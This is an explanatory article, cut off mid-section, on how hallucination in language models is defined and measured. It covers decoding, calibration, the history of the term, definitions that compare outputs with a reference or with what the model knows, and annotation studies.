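# Hallucination in language models: how it is defined and measured, and alternatives to counting unsupported statements

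## How a language model writes, and where the word "hallucination" came from

A hallucination is a plausible statement from a language model that is false or isn't supported by the material the model had to work from. For example, a chatbot might cite a court case that never took place, or a summary of a medical report might mention a drug that isn't in the report. Language models are programs that continue text, and large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their errors are hard to spot. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older and simpler models often produced obvious nonsense, while current models make mistakes in fluent prose.

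Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for publications from 2013 to 2023, found 333 that defined the term for language models, and concluded that no consistent definition exists. Some of the disagreement comes from the word's history, and some from the way language models produce text, which allows people to locate the error in several places.

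### One token at a time

Software first splits text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) uses the customary conversion of about 75 words to 100 tokens. Developers train a model on trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, by adjusting the numbers inside it until it gives high probability to the token that actually came next. Later rounds of training turn the model from one that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, but it still generates text the same way.

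At each step the model takes in the text so far, known as the context, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Suppose the context ends with "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three tokens have any probability: Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3, Melbourne 0.1. These numbers are invented, but real distributions have the same form, with a very long tail of low-probability tokens.

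Decoding is the step that picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here the answer is always Canberra. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model with the same prompt answers Canberra about six times in ten and names a wrong city the other four.

Most systems that sample also have a setting called temperature, written T, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again sum to one:

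new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description of the trade-off, in which low temperature restricts the output to high-probability predictions and high temperature increases both variety and the risk of error. This description holds when the most probable token is correct. But if the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.3 as the capital of Australia, a lower temperature would make the wrong answer more frequent, and greedy decoding would produce it every time.

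The system then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until a special token marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor per token, each depending on everything before it:

P(answer | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

This feedback means that one error can lead to others. Once "Sydney" is in the context, the model predicts how to continue a sentence that already contains it, so a remark about the harbour becomes more likely. The ordinary loop cannot delete a token, so later text can only retract it. Brunello lists this failure as "snowballing", in which one poor token early on compromises the rest of the sequence because the text that follows stays fluent by staying consistent with it.

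No step in the loop compares the text with the world. A chatbot with web search adds the pages it retrieves to the context, and a "reasoning" model writes out long working before its answer. Both can help a good deal, but they only add more context, and the model still generates the answer token by token.

### Layers and hidden states

The network that turns the context into a distribution is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. Each layer in turn then updates every list, mixing in information from the lists of earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

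A language model does a good deal of computation before each token, and the next-token distribution is the final output of that computation. Two contexts can produce nearly the same distribution from quite different hidden states. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record these states and look for patterns that go with errors, but users of a commercial chatbot get only the text and, with some services, the token probabilities.

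### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Entropy is a single number for how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the Canberra example, this gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits. Three equally likely cities would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. A model that put 0.98 on one city and 0.01 on each of the others would have an entropy of 0.16 bits. Entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so a model that put 0.98 on Sydney would have the same low entropy as one that put 0.98 on Canberra, the correct answer.

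Calibration measures how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right, on average. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred answers. If it is calibrated, about seventy are right; if only fifty are right, it is overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets about thirty of those answers wrong, and calibration doesn't show which ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, but adds that this concerns their internal probabilities. A user who reads "The capital is Sydney" doesn't see those probabilities.

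To find individual errors, researchers build detectors that give each answer a suspicion score. They usually measure a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly picked error above a randomly picked correct answer. Suppose a model gives five answers, and the detector scores the two wrong ones 0.9 and 0.4 and the three right ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every wrong answer above every right one gets 1.

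AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but destroys any calibration the scores had. AUROC also doesn't measure how often the model errs, so a detector can reach 0.83 on a model that is wrong half the time or on one that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

### Where the word came from

The medical term predates computing by well over a century. *Hallucinations and related concepts* (Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2015) credits the French psychiatrist Esquirol with bringing it into psychiatry. Doctors before him spoke of visions, but he wanted a general word because nobody would speak of "visions of hearing". He defined a person who hallucinates as having "a thorough conviction of the perception of a sensation" when no external object has touched the senses. He held that the person is convinced of a perception but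 has none, and that the material of the hallucination comes from memory and imagination. Later writers shortened his definition to "perception without an object" and often misattributed that phrase to him.

In *Why "Hallucination"?*, Pearson (2024) traces the word's two origins in computing through the early papers. The oldest known use for text is in Tait's 1982 Cambridge thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*. Tait was criticising FRUMP, an early text-parsing technique that worked from expectations about what a text would contain. When those expectations were wrong, FRUMP still matched the text to them, which Tait called the "hallucination of matches". Tait was bothered less by the wrong analysis than by the absence of any sign that something had gone wrong, and thought it would probably be better for the system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the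 text, a response researchers now call abstention.

In image processing, hallucination was originally the goal. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis used the word for the first stage of a system for cleaning up fingerprint images, in which a network generates plausible clean fingerprint patterns from random input. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) increased the resolution of small, blurry pictures of faces by a factor of four to eight in each dimension, filling in detail based on what frontal images of faces generally look like. The resulting image has 16 to 64 times as many pixels as the original, and the extra ones "are, in effect, hallucinated". According to Maleki and colleagues, computer vision researchers only later began to use the word for errors as well, such as when a captioning program mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

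The present meaning of "hallucination" took hold in machine translation, though the older papers contradict Brunello's claim that translation researchers were the first to use the term. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they found easily with a simple search. Work on automatic summaries used it similarly, for content inconsistent with the source document. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) had already applied the word to a model that invented web addresses and had no source text to follow.

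OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of "hallucination" outside computer science before that date; afterwards medicine, law and other fields produced their own. The Cambridge dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023. The word's meaning had also shifted. A translation or summary can be checked against its original, but most questions to a chatbot come without a source text, so people began to check answers against facts about the world, which is a much less clear-cut standard.

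### Objections to the metaphor

Many who write about the term dislike it, though some of their reasons are stronger than others. One objection is that a language model perceives nothing. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) makes this objection and adds that a model has no beliefs in the conventional sense. de Boer and colleagues agree about text models but would accept the word, as an analogy of function, for speech recognition, where a program such as OpenAI's Whisper may transcribe silence or background noise as words that nobody spoke. The objection is correct, but it counts more against applying the definition "perception without an object" to language models than against applying Esquirol's, whose account of memory and imagination working without the senses fits them fairly well. Esquirol's definition also requires conviction, however, and a confident tone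 in a text does not prove that the model has any.

In an article summarised in Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo call the word "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising to patients, since it associates a symptom of mental illness with software faults. They prefer labels for specific errors, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization".

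Other critics worry about the word's effect on the public. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* warns that the metaphor obscures what is happening and slows work on reliability. Bender and Inie's *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) goes further and rejects even "mistakes" and "make up" as too human. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni use "strategic polysemy" to describe how terms like this one carry a narrow technical sense and a broad human-like sense at once. The abstract of their paper appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Some critics suspect that the industry chose the word for its promotional value. Pearson, who shares their politics, checked this suspicion against the record, which does not support it as an explanation of the word's origin, because Tait and Mjolsness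 were writing decades before companies had products like ChatGPT to promote.

The objection that matters most for measurement, which Pearson takes from Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, is that "hallucination" suggests a lapse in a system that otherwise reports reality, when the same loop produces both the correct answer, "Canberra", and the incorrect one, "Sydney". Such critics have proposed other names, including "bullshit" and "confabulation", each of which implies a different theory of the error. Müller and colleagues take the critiques seriously but observe that a new name does not remove the measurement problem, because users still encounter confident falsehoods and have to decide what to do about them.

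The same loop can produce the same text from different internal states, however. Suppose a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A fact-checker with an atlas can mark the answer wrong from the text alone. Someone with access to the probabilities might find that the model gave Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.3, which would make the answer an unlucky draw, or that it gave Sydney 0.98. These two cases probably need different remedies. Someone who followed the answer token by token could say at which step it went wrong and how much of the later text followed from that step. Müller and colleagues write that the existing categories of hallucination "classify the text". It is still an open question whether hallucination is a property of the finished text, of the state of the model that produced it, or of the process that leads from that state to the text.

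## Definitions that compare the text with a reference

Most definitions of hallucination treat it as an error in the finished text. A claim is one checkable statement taken from a model's answer, and the reference is whatever someone checks it against: a supplied document, a knowledge base, the web or the facts of the world. A claim is unsupported if the chosen reference does not back it up, whether or not it is true. The definitions differ in which reference they use and in how they treat claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.

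An invented example helps to tell them apart. Suppose a model receives this source:

> The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. Its architect was Jørn Utzon of Denmark. Utzon resigned from the project in 1966.

It writes this summary:

> The Sydney Opera House, designed by the Danish architect Jørn Utzon, opened in 1966. It stands on Bennelong Point and has a copper roof.

The summary's opening year contradicts the source. Bennelong Point is a true addition, since the building stands there but the source doesn't mention it. The copper roof is a false addition, because the real roof has ceramic tiles. The summary also omits Utzon's resignation.

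### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that isn't there. Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another model called Goldsmith "Nigel", a name that isn't in the article, so that error is extrinsic.

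Many later papers use a slightly different version. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. "Nigel" contradicts "Zac", so it would move from extrinsic to intrinsic. Maynez and colleagues also describe a journalist who writes "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. They class this as intrinsic, but it contradicts nothing, so it would be extrinsic under the later definition. "Opened in 1966" is intrinsic under both definitions because it contradicts the source with a year taken from the source.

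To see how common these errors were, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four by programs and one by the BBC's journalists. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked the unsupported words. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. By this standard, 73% to 79% of each program's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists', so the journalists did worse than the best program. Fewer of the journalists' summaries had intrinsic errors (7%, against 17% to 20% for the programs), but more had extrinsic errors (73%) than any program's. The BBC uses the journalists' summaries as the opening sentences of its articles, and they often contain true details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

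The researchers therefore ran a second check, in which annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the programs' hallucinated summaries were true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. For the best program, 27% of summaries were faithful and another 8% were unfaithful but true. All three annotators had to judge the whole summary true, so a true addition went uncounted if the summary also contained a false detail or if one annotator disagreed. The programs were also small and predate chatbots by years, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about current models. But the journalists' result doesn't depend on the programs, and it shows that unsupported text is not necessarily an error.

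*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. The extrinsic class can therefore include answers to questions asked without a source document. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. This hallucination is extrinsic because nothing in the training data supports it.

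The mention of Bennelong Point in the Opera House summary, an extrinsic hallucination under the 2020 definition, is intrinsic under the new one. Bang and colleagues count content that the input doesn't support as intrinsic, and the mention is no longer extrinsic because plenty of web pages give the building's location. Two papers that report a rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore be counting different things. The new definition is also hard to apply, since outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that models have trained on Wikipedia and by asking about things that don't exist.

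### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the text the model was given, and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits Lei Huang and colleagues with proposing faithfulness and factuality to replace intrinsic and extrinsic. An answer can be factual but unfaithful, as in the Bennelong Point example, or faithful but not factual, as when a summary accurately repeats a mistake in its source.

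Researchers disagree on whether "hallucination" should include factual errors. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes them as one of three types. Input-conflicting answers depart from what the user supplied, such as a summary that renames the user's friend Hill as Lucas. Context-conflicting answers contradict themselves, such as one that begins by discussing Adam Silver, the head of the NBA, and ends by discussing his predecessor, Stern. Fact-conflicting answers contradict established knowledge or cannot be confirmed by it.

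Bang and colleagues separate factuality from hallucination because factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial, whereas hallucination can be judged against the input or the training data alone. They also argue that the remedies differ. Abstaining when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to the facts it can supply, while access to fresh documents lets it give correct answers it would otherwise have missed. The second argument is better than the first. Some facts are in dispute, but the date the Opera House opened is easy to look up, and hardly anyone can check what a model's training data included about it.

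Annotators can also record both whether the source supports a detail and whether the detail is true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) sorts the names and other entities in summaries into four groups: non-hallucinated, factual hallucination, non-factual hallucination and intrinsic hallucination. True additions get their own label, so each user of the data can decide whether they matter. A writer of news summaries may welcome them, but a lawyer who needs to know what a contract contains probably won't.

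### Omission and logical consequence

None of the classes so far covers omissions. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, considers them alongside the other errors, using programs that turn data into sentences. If the input states that a place is a restaurant, serves Italian food and is cheap, the program should express all three facts.

The analysis rests on logical consequence. B follows from A, written A ⊨ B, if B is true whenever A is true. Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner had already proposed that a program hallucinates if its output doesn't follow from the input, and omits something if the input doesn't follow from the output. van Deemter compares their scheme with that of Ji and colleagues and combines the two:

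| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | omission | no label | 1: too weak |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | 2: too strong |
| "a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | 3a: independent |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | 3b: contradiction |

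Each of the two older schemes gives the same label to different errors. Dušek and Kasner's scheme doesn't distinguish the veggie restaurant in the third row from the Norwegian one, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the input. Ji and colleagues' scheme gives both veggie restaurants the same label, although one description omits the cuisine and the price. Van Deemter tests whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If neither does, he asks whether the output contradicts the input. Two more subclasses cover outputs that are always true ("Italian or not") and outputs that contradict themselves ("a veggie steak restaurant").

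The classes apply to a whole text and don't measure how much is wrong with it. The Opera House summary falls into class 3b because of its wrong year, and it would stay there even if someone corrected everything else. "The cat is on the mat" gets the same label as "a veggie restaurant", since both are logically independent of the input.

Summaries are also supposed to leave things out. A good summary should follow from its source, but the source needn't follow from the summary, so van Deemter accepts that the omission test needs substantial changes for summaries. Someone has to decide which facts matter. Utzon's resignation, for example, is essential in a history of the building but probably not in a guide for tourists.

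Some misleading texts contain no unsupported claim. If a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, listeners will infer that none is coming. Van Deemter calls it a half truth when an employee boasts of a permanent job at a company without adding that the company is nearly bankrupt. A checker that reads too literally could also object to an acceptable phrase, such as "wall-to-wall sunshine", because the weather data mention no walls. It also isn't clear whether "a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C.

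### A reference world, a view and a conflict policy

Surveys of usage confirm that the definitions have diverged. Pranav Venkit and colleagues audited 103 publications on language technology and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, that work found shifting definitions and a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how affected users experience it. Usage varies even within a narrow field. Maleki and colleagues list two 2023 definitions from work on language models and climate change. One covers text that is semantically wrong or that the input doesn't support, and the other also covers partly supported answers and dishonest references.

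*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template meant to include the existing definitions as special cases. The template starts with a reference world, W, which determines what counts as true for the task. For a summary, W might be just the source document. Formally, W consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible interaction histories (such as instructions and dialogue) and rules for which combinations are allowed.

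The view, V(W, x), is the part of that world available for a given input x. A summariser has the whole document, while a chatbot without web search has only the question and what it retained from training. The conflict policy, P, specifies which source takes precedence when two conflict. For example, a retrieved document might override the model's memory.

Together these give each claim c a truth value:

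T(x, c) = true, false or unknown, given W and P

Someone then splits the answer y into its claims. The answer hallucinates if at least one of them is false:

y hallucinates ⇔ some claim c in y has T(x, c) = false

Liu and colleagues work through four settings:

| Task | Reference world | What the model can see | Conflict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | the document | the whole document | the document is the only authority |
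| Answering a factual question | the facts of the world | the question only | the world overrides the model's memory |
| Answering from retrieved documents | the document collection and general knowledge | the retrieved documents | documents override memory |
| Operating a web page | the current page | the page's code | the page overrides the instructions |

The first row corresponds to faithfulness and the second to factuality. When the reference world is the training data, the template roughly matches Bang and colleagues' class of extrinsic hallucinations. The fourth row extends the idea to agents, models that take actions. Suppose a user tells an agent to click "Submit", but the form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent says it is clicking "Submit", it hallucinates, because its text implies a button that isn't there. If it reads the buttons correctly but clicks the wrong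 one, it has made a planning error instead.

The template fits the older definitions less neatly than this table suggests, because it doesn't count an unknown claim as a hallucination. The Opera House source doesn't mention a location or a roof. If both additions are therefore unknown, neither is a hallucination, whereas Maynez and colleagues count both. Liu and colleagues' summary example has a rule that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". If "complete" means that anything missing from the article is false, both additions are hallucinations again, but then the true claim that the Opera House stands on Bennelong Point is labelled false. Counting "unknown" as an error in some tasks would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues do so for all unverifiable content, even an idea for a research paper, though they admit that such content isn't always harmful.

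The other difficulty is that Liu and colleagues' formula defines an error in the text and doesn't show whether the model had a wrong picture of the world or made a bad guess. They describe hallucination as "inaccurate (internal) world modeling", and want to exclude cases in which a model may detect its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. But their formula contains only the claims and the reference, so a confident wrong guess makes T false whatever happened inside the network. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements.

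The template is most useful when a program can compute the truth of every claim. Liu and colleagues suggest chess, where the board and rules are the reference world. If a model generates the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move, but a pawn is in the way, the program can mark the claim false without human review.

The next table applies the definitions to the Opera House summary. Van Deemter's classes apply to whole texts, so his row shows the class of a summary that is complete and accurate except for the fault in question.

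| Definition | "opened in 1966" | "stands on Bennelong Point" | "has a copper roof" | resignation left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | intrinsic | extrinsic, factual | extrinsic, not factual | no label |
| Ji and colleagues | intrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic | no label |
| Bang and colleagues | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic, and extrinsic unless training data support it | no label |
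| Zhang and colleagues | input- and fact-conflicting | input-conflicting | input- and fact-conflicting | incompleteness, a separate problem |
| Faithfulness | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful | no error |
| Factuality | false | true | false | no error |
| van Deemter | 3b: contradiction | 2: too strong | 2: too strong | 1: too weak |
| Liu and colleagues, source as a complete world | false | false | false | no label |
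| Liu and colleagues, source as a world with gaps | false | unknown | unknown | no label |
| Liu and colleagues, real world | false | true | false | no label |

Every definition in the table counts the wrong year as an error. Only some count the true addition, so the choice of definition could greatly change the score of a system that adds a lot of correct background. Most do not count the omission.

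### Hard cases

Bang and colleagues illustrate the problem of outdated facts with a hypothetical model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although Paris has since hosted the 2024 games. They call this a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. Under a definition based on current facts, the answer is an error. Under Liu and colleagues' template, it could be classified either way, depending on whether W is the world of 2023 or of today. They leave benchmarks for a changing world to future work. Distinguishing outdated answers from hallucinations may help a developer choose a remedy, but a user who wanted the current answer still gets a wrong one.

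Sources can be wrong. Suppose a misprint in the Opera House source gave the opening year as 1937. A summary that corrected the year to 1973 would count as an intrinsic hallucination even though it was true, while a summary that repeated the error would count as faithful. The correction would also fail the truth check that Maynez and colleagues ran, because their annotators had to treat any summary that contradicted the document as not factual. Bang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and the model answers "Paris" when asked where the games took place according to the document. They call the answer hallucinated even though it may be factual. This seems right for a question about the document, but "Paris" would be more useful to someone who wanted to know where the games took place. Bang and colleagues accept that whether agreement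 with the document or factual accuracy matters more depends on the application.

A question can also contain the mistake. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in the country. If the user's message were the reference, accepting the premise would be faithful. Liu and colleagues give priority to the retrieved page, so they mark the capital and its location as false. But they mark the population as unknown, because nobody knows how many people live in the fictional Freedonia. They are therefore judging the capital by the real world and the population by the world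 of the film. If they used the real world throughout, all three claims would be false.

Maynez and colleagues write that open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, requires a model to hallucinate. Almost every sentence of a novel would be an error if the reference were the facts of the world. A model can still make errors when the reference is the story itself, for example by giving a character brown eyes in one chapter and blue eyes in the next, which fits the context-conflicting class of Zhang and colleagues. It is less clear what counts as a hallucination when a model answers questions about fiction. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage,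 while one who works on factual questions might accept it as true.

A hedge can make it unclear what a statement claims. "The roof may be copper" could be a claim about the roof or only about what is possible. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, faced this problem when they collected 20,000 answers to questions about images and had people mark the hallucinations. Their paper describes expressions of uncertainty as desirable behaviour that annotators shouldn't mark. The instructions are stricter, telling annotators to leave the words "it looks like" unmarked but to judge the claim those words qualify. If the photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach, an annotator who follows them would mark "Thailand" in both "This is a beach in Thailand" and "This might be a beach in Thailand". Müller and colleagues object to this kind of labelling because a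 hedged error that a reader notices and discounts differs from a confident one that the reader acts on.

A model can reason wrongly from correct facts. Suppose it writes that Utzon resigned in 1966 and the Opera House opened in 1973, nine years later. Both dates are right, but the gap is seven years. Most definitions cover this error if the checker treats "nine years later" as a separate claim. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies such errors separately, as logical inconsistencies.

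They also count some entirely true answers as hallucinations. A "procedural hallucination" contains only true statements, but the model reached them through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. Lucky guesses matter because the next guess may be wrong. But their formula ignores the reasoning and checks only that each statement is true and that no single item in the training data supports it. A sound conclusion that combines two documents could therefore count as a hallucination, while a bad argument for a fact stated on some web page would not. Nobody can apply the intended definition from the answer alone, since the same true sentence can come from good reasoning or from a guess.

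### How annotators draw the line

Some annotation guidelines settle these cases with explicit rules. Mickus and colleagues define hallucination as content that the image contradicts or doesn't support. They ignore omissions because they want to know whether an answer is true of the image, not whether it covers everything in it. Annotators mark the smallest span of text that would need changing or deleting to make the answer correct. Unverifiable facts count as hallucinations, so annotators mark the claim that the beach is in Thailand, but not "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The annotator has to recognise the tower to apply this rule, so what counts as support depends partly on what the annotator knows.

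Other guidelines are more lenient. In a pilot study of commercial advertisements, van Deemter and his colleagues encourage annotators to overlook phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", even when the input doesn't mention atmosphere, because a customer would struggle to prove them false in court. As van Deemter acknowledges, annotators then judge whether the text is likely to be true instead of whether it follows from the input, which moves them from faithfulness towards factuality.

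Detailed instructions still leave a good deal of disagreement. Mickus and colleagues had three people annotate each answer, after training on practice items and a briefing. They measured agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from random labels. With two possible labels, the score is

agreement score = 1 − 2 × (share of annotator pairs that disagree)

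The agreement score was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, which means that two annotators disagreed about 30% of the time. For answers in which human writers had planted one type of error, the score was 0.57, which means that they disagreed about 21% of the time.

Annotators who agree that an answer is wrong may still disagree on how much of it is wrong. One model was asked in French what a black sheep in a photograph was doing, and replied that it was grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators found a hallucination, but two marked separate phrases and the third marked the entire answer. A count of hallucinated words would therefore depend heavily on the annotator.

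## Definitions that depend on what the model knows

A definition that looks only at the text gives a false sentence the same label whichever model wrote it. Some researchers object that identical sentences can be different failures, depending on what the model learned in training and what it can recall. Suppose someone asks four imaginary models for the capital of Australia, and all four answer "Sydney":

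| Failure | What the model learned | What happens when someone asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | nothing about which city is the capital | it guesses a famous Australian city |
| Learned but not recalled | that Canberra is the capital | the question doesn't bring out the fact, though the opening of an encyclopedia article might |
| Recalled but not given | that Canberra is the capital | Canberra comes up in the network's computation, or even in its written working, but the answer is still Sydney |
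| Learned wrongly | that Sydney is the capital, from text that repeated the mistake | it repeats what it learned |

Researchers usually infer what a model knows from its behaviour, because nobody can reliably look inside a network to see whether it contains a given fact. They say a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly under certain conditions, and their estimates depend heavily on which conditions they choose.

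### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate ignorance (HK−) from error despite knowledge (HK+). They ask a model the same question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If none of the six answers is correct, they count the question as a case of ignorance. If all six are correct, they treat the model as knowing the answer and ask again with a different prompt. They count a wrong answer to that prompt as an error despite knowledge. They leave out questions that the model answers correctly one to five times.

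The new prompts range from harmless to misleading. The mildest is a request for truthful answers. Another is a story, with typing mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. The most misleading begins with three other questions, each followed by a wrong answer. The researchers tried the prompts on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using two standard collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions whose answers they knew. Even the request for truthful answers led to errors on 4% to 12%. Llama 3.1 had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

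These percentages are shares of the questions a model knows, not of its errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives the figures needed to convert them. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 answered 66% of questions correctly in all six attempts and 31% in none. When asked for truthful answers, it then got 5.3% of the 66% wrong, or about 3.5% of all questions. If it still got the 31% wrong, about nine in ten of its errors came from not knowing the answer.

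To test whether the two labels mark a real difference, the 2024 paper added an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge but only about 1% to 3% of those from ignorance. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked the errors despite knowledge because the model answers those questions correctly under another prompt, so almost any change of prompt might bring back the right answer.

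*HACK* has a better check, known as steering, which changes the hidden states directly. The researchers average the hidden states that go with correct answers (F) and with errors (H), then push a new hidden state E in the direction of the correct ones, with a number α setting the strength:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

This adds no outside facts, so it should work mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made when the model had the answer and 5% to 7% of those made when it did not. The difference was consistent across models and prompts, although most errors of both types were not corrected.

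### Missing facts and unrecalled facts

A model may have stored a fact even if it fails six times with one kind of prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a more generous test. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage before each fact, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. The model had to complete the sentence or, in a second task, answer a question at the end of the passage.

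They then asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. One of their facts is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where the band first played, and a reverse question asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The model answered each question eight times, and its grade was

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

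A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions.

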